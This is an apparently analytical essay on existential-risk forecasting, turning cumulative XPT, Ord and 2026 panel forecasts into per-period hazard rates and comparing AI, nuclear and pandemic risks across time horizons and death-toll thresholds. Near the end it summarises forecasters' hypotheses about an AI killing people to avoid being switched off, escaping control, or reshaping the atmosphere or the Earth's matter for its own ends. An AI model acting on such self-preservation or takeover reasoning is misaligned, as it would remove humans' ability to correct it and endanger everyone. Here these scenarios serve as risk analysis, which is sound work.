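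Some individual answers were also incoherent. One participant later recalled people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. Coarse rounding causes a milder problem. In a survey of college graduates that the institute ran alongside the tournament, the median estimate for the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons was 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. From these medians, the formula gives no risk between 2030 and 2050, which few respondents can have meant.

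The change in scoring rule is unlikely to be the main cause of the jump in the AI rate. The jump falls exactly where scoring changed from accuracy to predicting other participants' answers, but the nuclear catastrophe rate does not jump there.

Even perfectly accurate medians would give only the average risk for each interval. The superforecasters' 0.73% by 2050 could come from a steady risk over twenty years or from a single dangerous year in the 2040s. Taking the averages literally leads to odd conclusions, such as AI overtaking nuclear war as a cumulative extinction risk before the end of 2031, within a year of the sudden rise in the rate.

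### Clancy's annual rates for pandemics

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used the same formula for pandemics. Clancy asked whether faster science would still be worth having if it also let small groups engineer deadlier viruses. He calls the period when they can do this the "time of perils", and the answer depends partly on how much the annual risk rises when it begins. The XPT's post-tournament survey covered pathogen catastrophe and extinction only for 2100, but forecasters gave figures for all three dates for pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years.

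| Pandemic killing over 1% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Annual, 2023–30 | Annual, 2030–50 | Annual, 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Engineered, experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| Natural, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Natural, experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.07% |

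Both groups' rates for engineered pandemics rise after 2030, as the time of perils hypothesis predicts. Clancy calls this weak evidence, because most of the changes are much smaller than the spread of opinion and only 14 biosecurity experts took part. The experts' rate for natural pandemics also rises by half, so some of the increase may be unrelated to engineering. Clancy counts seven years in the first interval, although the questions ran to the end of 2030. Using eight years lowers the experts' first rate for engineered pandemics from 0.18% to 0.15%.

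The experts' rate for engineered pandemics then falls by a factor of seven after 2050. One possible reason is that their figure for 2100, 10.25%, includes futures in which humanity has already died out or AI has changed the world so much that such pandemics no longer happen. Clancy estimated from other XPT answers that experts saw about a 30% chance of one of these outcomes by 2100. Extinction from other causes made up 5.1 percentage points of this, and transformative AI made up the other 25. For transformative AI, Clancy used AI experts' median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year. Dividing 10.25% by the roughly 70% chance of neither outcome gives 14.6%, which raises the annual rate after 2050 from 0.05% to 0.13%.

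This correction is too large. A pandemic in 2040 counts towards the 10.25% even if AI transforms the world in 2080, but the division is valid only if that sequence is impossible. Dividing each year's risk by the chance that no break has happened yet gives about 0.06% a year after 2050. The mistake has little effect on Clancy's main results, which do not use the rate for those years.

Someone who thinks AI will probably have destroyed or transformed the world by 2060 also has a reason to give a low figure for existential risk from nuclear war after that date, even if they think nuclear weapons are very dangerous.

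To estimate when the time of perils might begin, Clancy assumed that the rate jumps once before 2050 and then stays at its new level. The total by 2050 is fixed, so a later jump has to be larger. For the experts, Clancy preferred a jump in 2037, for which his formula gives 0.53% a year (his summary table has 0.58%). For the superforecasters, he preferred 2038 and 0.08% a year. He chose the years by judgement because three dated forecasts aren't enough to determine when the jump happens.

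### Dated forecasts from 2026

The XPT's forecasts are from 2022, and expectations about AI have changed considerably since then. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power now put AGI in the 2030s. It also cites a large expert survey in which the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey.

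The best new source of dated risk forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel about an AI catastrophe, defined as in the XPT. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. The rates below are based on a period of four and a half years, ending at the end of 2030.

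| AI catastrophe, median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Per million per year, to 2030 | 2031–50 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 180 | 460 | 200 |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% | 2,200 | 2,100 | 1,100 |

In the rapid scenario, the annual risk no longer starts near zero. It is about the same before and after 2030, then halves after 2050. This pattern is a poor fit for the view that the risk is concentrated in a single transition. AI surpasses people by 2030, yet only a tenth of the century's risk falls before the end of that year, and half falls after 2050. The median expert seems to hold something closer to the mixed view, in which substantial danger remains long after the technology arrives.

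The new figures don't show whether experts have become more worried. The XPT's AI experts gave 12% by 2100 without any condition, higher than the panel's 10% assuming rapid progress. But the panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, so the difference may come from who answered.

The panel's published results include no separate nuclear forecast. Comparing its AI rates with the XPT nuclear experts' rates gives a rough update, since the two sets of forecasts were made four years apart. With rapid AI progress, AI catastrophe is 1.8 times as likely per year as nuclear catastrophe up to 2030, 1.7 times from 2031 to 2050, and 1.1 times after that. AI leads throughout, so the choice of horizon no longer reverses the order. With slow progress, the ratios are 0.14, 0.4 and 0.2, so nuclear war leads throughout, and the ranking now depends more on the pace of AI progress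 than on the date.

The experts' answers about catastrophe from any cause are consistent with this. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Metaculus also has catastrophe questions for several hazards, but they all use the date 2100, so they don't give rates for separate periods.

How much weight each scenario deserves depends on when advanced AI arrives, and the panel's dates may be too late. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050. The experts also predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4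 hours. The best system managed about 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but before it closed METR had measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the panel underestimates progress towards AGI as much as it underestimated progress on this benchmark, the rapid scenario is likelier than the panellists think.

### Asking for the whole distribution

Forecasters could avoid much of this reconstruction by reporting a full probability distribution over time. In 2020, staff at Ought, a research organisation, asked users of an online forum for such distributions for existential catastrophe. Each participant assigned probabilities to intervals of their choice up to 2120 and put the rest, including the chance that no catastrophe ever happens, after that date. By late September, eight people had answered. Their average distribution put 19.3% of the probability before 2120, with the greatest risk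 in 2040.

Several participants explained how they had built their curves. Two started with their distribution for when AGI will arrive and multiplied it by a chance of about 50% that things go badly, which is the single-transition model. One of them added a small background risk for everything else. The other assumed that the remaining risks would hardly affect the total, but the resulting curve made the 2030s seven times as dangerous as the 2090s. This participant then doubted having strong enough evidence for such a large difference, which a single figure for the century would not have shown.

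Eight volunteers from one forum don't represent expert opinion, but the format would work equally well with a better sample. In a less demanding version, forecasters give a total probability and then the dates by which the cumulative probability will reach a quarter, half and three-quarters of that total. The expert panel's AGI question uses this form, with quartile dates of 2039, 2050 and 2065. Combined with the 80% total, these dates imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

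The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question about a smaller kind of AI disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, with a quarter of that chance falling by 2031 and half by 2035. The implied rates are about 3% a year to 2031, 5% from 2032 to 2035 and 4% from 2036 to 2050. The experts apparently expected a fairly steady risk of such a disaster starting now, without a transition having to happen first.

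Forecasters still have to agree on what the date refers to. One participant in the 2020 thread dated an existential catastrophe to the moment when it becomes too late to prevent, rather than to the death of the last human. These two dates might be months apart for an asteroid and decades apart for a gradual loss of control to AI. Two people with identical expectations would then draw different curves if they chose different dates.

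## Extending a figure to later centuries

None of the XPT's main questions looks beyond 2100, and Ord's table stops at about 2120. Anyone who wants to know how long humanity is likely to last has to supply the rest of the hazard curve. The simplest way is to repeat the century figure. With Ord's total of 1 in 6, the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe for ten centuries is

(5/6)^10 = 16%.

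Ord's table gives a reason to doubt this. If the 10% risk from unaligned AI comes from a single transition that ends within the century, only the other risks continue, at about 6.7% per century. Humanity then has a 45% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe through all ten centuries. If the other risks also nearly disappear after the first century, the chance stays close to 83%.

Every curve in the next table starts with a risk of 1 in 6 in the first century.

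| Hazard curve | Chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10 centuries | For 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 16.7% per century | 16% | 0.000001% |
| Constant, but equally likely to be 1% or 32.3% | 46% | 18% |
| AI risk ends after one century, other risks stay at 6.7% | 45% | 0.09% |
| 16.7% for two centuries, then 0.1% | 69% | 63% |
| 16.7% for one century, then 0.1% | 83% | 75% |
| Hazard rate halves every century | 69% | 69% |

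Under the first five curves, catastrophe is eventually certain because the risk never falls below some fixed level. Humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only under the last curve, where the risk keeps falling.

### Why a high risk can make safety less valuable

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad applies the same risk figure to each century to challenge the belief that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Many people who hold that belief also think the risk this century is very high, a view he calls existential risk pessimism and represents with a figure of 20%. He cites Ord, Rees and the 2008 conference survey as examples, although their figures describe three different outcomes.

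His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century the same value v and the same risk r, and treats every existential catastrophe as extinction. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r)/r.

At 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

In this model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv, however high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of surviving the century, but survival is worth only 5v because another catastrophe will probably come soon. Halving a 2% risk adds only one point, but survival is worth 50v, so both reductions are worth 0.5v. If people can instead remove a fixed number of percentage points, their work is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point from a 20% risk is worth 0.05v, compared with 0.5v for a 2% risk.

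Thorstad then tries more generous assumptions. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v when the risk is 20% per century, but 49,950v when it is 0.2%. Lowering the risk in every future century from 20% to 18% is worth five-ninths of a century. In each case, a high constant risk limits the gain by keeping the expected future short.

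### The time of perils

Pessimists can avoid this conclusion if the danger is temporary. The time-of-perils hypothesis, which people often attribute to the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose that the risk stays at r for N centuries and then falls permanently to r′. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

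fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − r′)/r′.

The first term is the value gained during the perilous centuries, which is always less than v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. With r at 20%, f at 10%, two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, the total is 0.036v + 0.016 × 999v, or 16v. (The paper's text gives 160 centuries for this case, but its table correctly gives 16.)

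The next table adds a column for a single perilous century to some of Thorstad's results.

| Later risk per century | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

If the perils don't end, the same cut is worth 0.1v. The hypothesis therefore supports very high values only if the dangerous period is short and later risk is very low.

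Uncertainty about how long the dangerous period will last strengthens the pessimist's case by raising the expected value of cutting risk. If the period is equally likely to last one century or nineteen, its average length is ten centuries. With a later risk of 0.1% per century, the cut is then worth about 10v, compared with 2.8v if the period is known to last ten centuries. Nearly all of the 10v comes from the chance that the period lasts only one century.

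Thorstad doubts that the drop will be large enough. One hope is that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting together instead of as separate nations. For a country with 5% of the world's population, unity would mean at most twenty times as many people to protect, and he thinks the pessimist needs a much larger change. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural hazards at only 1 in 10,000, compared with a total risk of 1 in 6. A hostile superintelligence that controlled the Earth could probably reach Mars too.

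*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), the first version of the argument, called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". The later paper finds the arguments for it inconclusive, which is easier to defend. A footnote sets aside the possibility that AI ends the time of perils, as too large a question for the paper. For anyone who shares Ord's view of which risks are greatest, that possibility is the most important reason to believe the hypothesis.

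### Cumulative and per-century risk

Confusing the risk in one century with the risk over the whole future can make a very ambitious goal look modest. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) gives an example from Bostrom, who assumed that the Earth could support 10^16 more lives over the next billion years and argued that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

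The calculation works only if the reduction applies to cumulative risk over the whole billion years. Preventing a catastrophe this century doesn't secure all 10^16 lives if another could follow in the next. For cumulative risk to fall by a millionth of a percentage point, humanity must end up with at least a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long. If the risk is the same every century, it can be no more than about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6), roughly 100,000 times lower than the pessimist's 20%.

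Much of the difficulty comes from assuming a constant rate of risk. Suppose someone expects the perils to end and gives humanity a 10% chance of lasting a billion years. On that view, lowering a 20% risk this century by just eight millionths of a percentage point would achieve Bostrom's reduction. Thorstad is right that Bostrom's figure needs a time horizon, but whether the goal is modest depends on how the risk changes over time.

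The distinction also affects estimates of how cost-effective it is to reduce risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. At the upper end of one of their models, which puts that risk at 0.008% per century, the cost was $31 per life-year saved, assuming that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another million years. Thorstad adds a total existential risk of 20% per century, which raises the cost to $12,500. If the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost is about $60,000. He estimates that the best global health programmes save a life-year for around $100. The three biosecurity figures use the same estimate of biological risk and differ only in their assumptions about later centuries.

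### Two replies to constant risk

Someone who expects a successful AI transition to bring lasting safety assumes that the hazard rate spikes and then stays close to zero. If the transition ends only AI risk, and Ord's other risks continue at 6.7% per century, surviving this century is worth about 15v and cutting this century's total risk by a tenth is worth only 0.25v. These values become astronomical only if the transition also brings under control pandemics, war and every dangerous technology that people might invent later.

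This may be unlikely, but even a small chance of it makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls from 20% to 0.01% after this century, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 20v, or 200 times its value at a constant 20%. Thorstad's argument is therefore much weaker against someone who is unsure about the time of perils than against someone who rejects it. The argument still gives a reason to doubt that the chance is as high as 10%, because a risk of 0.01% per century has to last for thousands of centuries to produce most of that value. People can reasonably disagree about whether anything could secure such a long period of safety.

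Another reply assumes that the risk per century is constant but unknown. As with nuclear war, long survival would be evidence that the risk was low all along. In the second row of the table of hazard curves, the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 32.3% per century. The expected value of the future is then about 50v, ten times what it would be if the risk were known to be 16.7%.

Uncertainty about the rate makes humanity's expected future much longer, but it doesn't change the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction f, because Thorstad's result of fv holds at every constant rate. It makes safety work more valuable only if people can remove a fixed number of percentage points regardless of the rate. Removing a tenth of a point is then worth about 0.05v instead of 0.006v.

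### Growth and the falling hazard rate

Economic growth might also make the risk fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a hazard rate δ that depends only on the level of technology, A. The chance of never having a human-made existential catastrophe is

S = exp(−∫δ(A) dt),

where the integral is the area under the hazard curve from now on. The two economists call this area cumulative risk, although it is not itself a probability and can exceed 1. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the area is finite, so the hazard rate has to fall towards zero, and quickly enough. A rate that falls in proportion to 1/t is too slow.

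In this model, faster technological development reduces the time that people spend at each dangerous level. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, a stage that lasts a century carries a 9.5% risk of catastrophe, while one that lasts fifty years carries a 4.9% risk. Faster development may increase the danger at first, because risky technologies arrive sooner, but it lowers the total risk if safer stages follow. If they don't, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed. It is also certain if all progress stops, because people would stay at the present level of danger forever.

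Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain why later stages might be safer by adding a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard rate rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve for pollution. The rate falls fast enough for lasting survival only if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly enough as people get richer.

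In their example, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today, which they chose to match the Stern Review's assumption. It peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has roughly a 65% chance of never suffering a human-made existential catastrophe. If the rate stayed at 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for just the next thousand years would be 37%. They chose some of the inputs, including the date of the peak, to make the illustration clear, so the 65% isn't a forecast. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise the 65% by about 0.7 percentage points.

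This argument applies most directly to state risks. If each new technology carries a one-off risk, as on the transition view of AI, developing it sooner doesn't in itself change the total risk. If developing several technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them one at a time, faster development can increase the total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the overall effect on transition risk is ambiguous, because faster growth may also lead people to take more precautions. In a later version (2025), they conclude that when some risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may well be high.

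Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model, by Aschenbrenner alone, for treating consumption rather than technology as the source of risk. The newer model addresses this by making risk depend on technology. His other objection, that governments may not spend enough on safety, remains serious because each country bears only part of the global risk and would prefer others to pay for reducing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy can reverse their result. They assume that all technologies speed up together, so the model doesn't support accelerating AI while safety methods develop at their old pace.

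### Three hazard structures fitted to the XPT

Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez compared three models of the chance that civilisation collapses unrecoverably within 1,000 years. The first assumes a time of perils, the second lets civilisation move between conditions with different risks, and the third makes the hazard rate depend on how technological capability and governance develop. The analysis combines the XPT's forecasts of extinction by 2100 with Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall's upper limit on natural risk.

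The median probability of collapse over a thousand years ranges across the models from about 1% to about 49%, or from 0.1% to 6.5% per century at a constant rate. Sepulveda-Jimenez attributes almost all of the difference to the choice of model structure, and reports that this difference is larger than the uncertainty within any one model. This is plausible, since the forecasts directly cover less than a tenth of the thousand years.

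The exact range deserves little weight. The low figure is labelled "post-alignment", so it may apply only if people have already made AI safe. Part of the difference would then come from that condition rather than from a hazard curve. The XPT's forecasts also cover extinction but not unrecoverable collapse. The analysis includes a parameter relating the two, but the data barely change its assumed value.

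### Ranking the risks over a thousand years

The ranking of the risks can change over a longer horizon even if everyone accepts Ord's figures for this century. The next table treats each risk separately, ignoring the chance that another catastrophe happens first.

| Risk | This century | Ten centuries, all rates constant | Ten centuries, AI risk only in the first | Ten centuries, all human-made risk only in the first |
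|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 10% | 65% | 10% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 29% | 29% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Natural hazards | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

AI is three times as large a risk as engineered pandemics this century. If AI risk comes from a one-time transition and pandemic risk stays the same each century, the cumulative risk from pandemics exceeds that from AI in the fourth century and is almost three times as large over the full millennium. If a safe transition also ends the danger from pandemics and nuclear war, AI remains the largest risk over the millennium, and natural hazards become as large a risk as nuclear war.

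Pandemics could therefore be a larger danger than AI over a thousand years without being more urgent now. Only 3.3 of the 29 percentage points of pandemic risk fall in this century, and later generations will have time to reduce the rest. If the AI transition comes in the next few decades, only people alive now can make it safer.

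## Death-toll thresholds and how they reorder the risks

The death toll used to define an outcome can change the ranking of risks as much as the time horizon can. The XPT superforecasters' median forecasts imply that, by 2100, nuclear war is almost twice as likely as AI to kill more than a tenth of humanity, but AI is five times as likely as nuclear war to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive.

### Thresholds from fifty people to everyone

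The lowest thresholds come from AI law. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of the most advanced models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's definition of "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

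New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now uses the same numbers and the same three kinds of conduct as California's SB 53, according to the current text in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the act's original, higher threshold as 100 or more deaths, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amendment that replaced it with California's definition. SB 53 also started higher, at more than 100 people, according to an earlier California Assembly committee analysis.

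A threshold of 50 makes sense in these laws because they determine which dangers companies assess and which incidents they report. But a company's assessment of "catastrophic risk" isn't comparable to an XPT forecast of "catastrophe". An incident that injured 51 people and killed nobody could qualify under the laws, whereas the XPT's threshold is about 800 million deaths. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 work, the median for 2050 was 62% for an AI disaster that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, but 1% to 5% for one that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

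Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, count a disaster with 10 million deaths as a global catastrophe, exclude one with 10,000, and deliberately leave the range in between vague. Many past disasters have killed more than 10 million people. The book's partial list includes both world wars, the 1918 influenza and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, all within about fifty years. By contrast, XPT superforecasters gave only a 9% chance that anything would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

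The Global Challenges Foundation also uses a 10% threshold. When Hadshar wrote up the XPT's results, Metaculus put the chance of an AI disaster killing more than 10% of people by 2100 at 3.99%, and the chance of one killing more than 95% at 1.9%. Hadshar lists the 1.9% figure among forecasts of extinction, with a note giving its actual threshold. A disaster that killed 95% of today's population would leave about 400 million survivors, 80,000 times as many as the XPT's definition of extinction allows.

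The next table puts these thresholds on one scale, assuming a world population of eight billion. It includes one million and one billion deaths, two thresholds from a survey discussed below.

| Threshold | Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | 0.0000006% at most | Nearly 8 billion |
| 1 million killed | 0.0125% | 7.999 billion |
| 10 million killed | 0.125% | 7.99 billion |
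| More than 10% killed | 10% | 7.2 billion |
| 1 billion killed | 12.5% | 7 billion |
| More than 95% killed | 95% | 400 million |
| Population below 5,000 | 99.99994% | 5,000 |
| No survivors | 100% | 0 |

The first row shows the smallest qualifying incident.

### From catastrophe to extinction

To cause extinction, a hazard has to cause a catastrophe and then kill nearly everyone who is left. So

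P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction given catastrophe).

The chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction depends on its cause, so a higher death-toll threshold can change how the risks rank. Dividing the XPT's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of that chance.

| Cause and group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction given catastrophe |
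|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons, nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens, superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Other natural causes, superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |

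Among superforecasters, the factor for AI is nearly ten times the factor for nuclear weapons, which more than offsets an AI catastrophe being about half as likely as a nuclear one.

Natural pathogens fall even further in the superforecasters' rankings, from third for catastrophe to last for extinction. The superforecasters consider asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes one-twentieth as likely as natural disease to kill a tenth of humanity, but more than twice as likely to kill almost everyone.

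The low factor for natural disease is easy to defend because, to cause extinction, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic to do this on its own. Even the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas, which killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population, left survivors.

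The 1% for engineered pathogens is less secure. Somebody could design a pathogen to spread for a long time before causing symptoms, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo hoped to kill everyone except its own several thousand members, which the XPT might have counted as extinction. The XPT's forecasters also answered two years before a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on mirror bacteria. These would be synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in existing life, and the group thought they would probably evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

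### Why a ratio of medians is only a rough guide

Like medians for two dates, medians for two death tolls may come from different people. Suppose three forecasters put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and the risk of extinction at 0.5%, 0.02% and 0.4%. They then believe that a catastrophe would end in extinction 50%, 1% and 4% of the time, and the median of those beliefs is 4%. But dividing the median extinction forecast (0.4%) by the median catastrophe forecast (2%) gives 20%. A reader who trusted all three forecasters equally would divide the average extinction forecast by the average catastrophe forecast and get 7%.

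The XPT's extinction question also doesn't cover exactly the catastrophes that end in extinction. A catastrophe in 2098 that led to extinction in 2103 would count only towards the catastrophe figure. A slow decline to below 5,000 people could count only towards the extinction figure. Such cases are probably rare for nuclear war, but they matter more for AI if the danger comes late in the century or builds up slowly.

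For AI, the ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk varies a good deal with the group and the date. The 16 superforecasters who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave medians of 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, a ratio of 5%, compared with 18% among all superforecasters. The ratio for all superforecasters rises from 1% for 2030 to 4% for 2050 and 18% for 2100. Some of that rise could reflect an expectation that later systems will be more capable of killing everyone, and some could come from the rough numbers people choose for tiny probabilities.

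Those 16 superforecasters gave a probability of extinction by AI barely above the 0.074% that superforecasters as a whole gave for nuclear weapons. The reversal may still hold among the 16, because participants who predicted others' forecasts well tended to give lower figures for extinction risk generally, and their nuclear figure may be lower too. The direction of the gap between AI and nuclear weapons is therefore much more certain than its fivefold size.

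Multiplying a catastrophe figure by these factors gives a range for extinction risk. The 2026 expert panel, for example, gave a 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid. Multiplying by 5%, 18% and 25% gives extinction risks of 0.5%, 1.8% and 2.5%. The true range is probably wider, since none of the three factors comes from people who were told to assume rapid progress.

### The 2008 conference survey

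The same reversal appears in the 2008 conference survey, which asked about separate hazards as well as total extinction risk. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median estimate of the chance that each hazard would kill at least one million people, at least one billion people or everyone before 2100. The last column below divides the extinction figure by the figure for at least one billion deaths.

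| Disaster before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction given 1 billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
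| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% | – |

Molecular nanotechnology, which would build machines with atomic precision, worried people more in 2008 than it does now. AI ranks seventh of the eight risks at the threshold of a million deaths but joint first for extinction. Natural pandemics drop from second to seventh.

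The 2008 participants and the XPT superforecasters both judged nuclear war more likely than AI to cause mass death, but AI more likely to cause extinction. The 2008 participants considered nuclear war twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people, and AI five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The superforecasters' ratios are 1.9 and 5.1. The mass-death thresholds are similar, since one billion people made up about 15% of the world's population in 2008 and the XPT's threshold is 10%. The ratios match closely even though the 2008 participants' extinction figures for both AI and nuclear war are about 13 times the superforecasters'.

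That agreement is suggestive, but the survey alone is weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom warn readers to treat the results with caution, and do not give the number of respondents. They left out blank answers, which could have raised the medians if some blanks meant zero. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes, and many XPT participants may have read the same arguments they had.

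The rows also count deaths differently. For wars, participants considered everyone killed in all wars before 2100, but for pandemics they considered only the biggest outbreak. Ten wars with 100,000 deaths each would therefore reach the threshold of a million, while ten such pandemics would not. This makes the first column a poor guide to how wars compare with pandemics. The difference matters much less for extinction, which can happen only once.

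The 100% for AI comes from two medians that both happened to be 5%, and a few people choosing 4% or 6% could have changed it. It therefore doesn't mean respondents were sure that a superintelligence that killed a billion people would kill the rest. Even so, the 2008 participants' estimates for a very bad AI disaster and for extinction were far closer together than those of the XPT's superforecasters.

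### Could AI kill the last survivors?

The superforecasters had more opportunity to discuss how hard it would be to kill all but 5,000 people. One XPT team described this difficulty as perhaps the most common argument against extinction by AI. Hadshar's notes quote the teams' reasons at length.

Several teams considered who would survive a catastrophe. About two million people live in the Sahara, and one team put the number of people in uncontacted tribes at around ten thousand, twice the XPT's threshold. An AI that killed people to avoid being switched off would have little reason to pursue those who couldn't switch it off. One team compared such people to raccoons, which nobody would try to exterminate because they pose no threat. Another doubted that even an AI whose goal was to collect raw materials would search every small island and jungle village for people.

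Forecasters also expected resistance, since an AI would need mines, chip factories and robots before it could do without people, and several nuclear-armed countries might try to destroy that infrastructure first. Others thought an AI might prefer to control people because they are useful, or look to space, where resources are far more plentiful.

Forecasters who gave higher figures often described extinction as a side effect. An AI might reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, cool the planet so that its computers run better, or convert the Earth's matter into computing hardware. Rival AI systems might fight over the future and kill everyone in the process. Some added that an advanced AI could develop technologies nobody has yet thought of, so known weapons are a poor guide to what it could do.

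How much remoteness protects people depends mainly on whether an AI would have to find them in order to kill them. If it would, the protection is strong, and the raccoon argument gives a good reason why the AI might not bother to look for them. But if an AI changed the air or the climate enough, remoteness would protect nobody. The raccoon comparison is less reassuring in that case, because people have exterminated many species that posed no threat, simply by taking over their habitat.

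The fires of a nuclear war burn out and most pandemics run short of hosts, but an AI still in control after the first wave of deaths could change its methods and kill survivors decades later. This is a sound reason to give AI a higher factor than nuclear war or pandemics, but whether that factor should be 5%, 18% or 50% depends mainly on the AI's goals. The XPT's deadline of 2100 also limits how much the extra decades could add.

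### How many people a nuclear winter would kill

The number of deaths from a nuclear war depends heavily on the weather afterwards. According to *Public health and nuclear winter*, explosions in cities and industrial areas start large fires that may send smoke into the stratosphere. No rain falls there to wash it out, so the smoke stays up for several years and spreads around the globe. It blocks sunlight, and crops fail even in countries that were not bombed.

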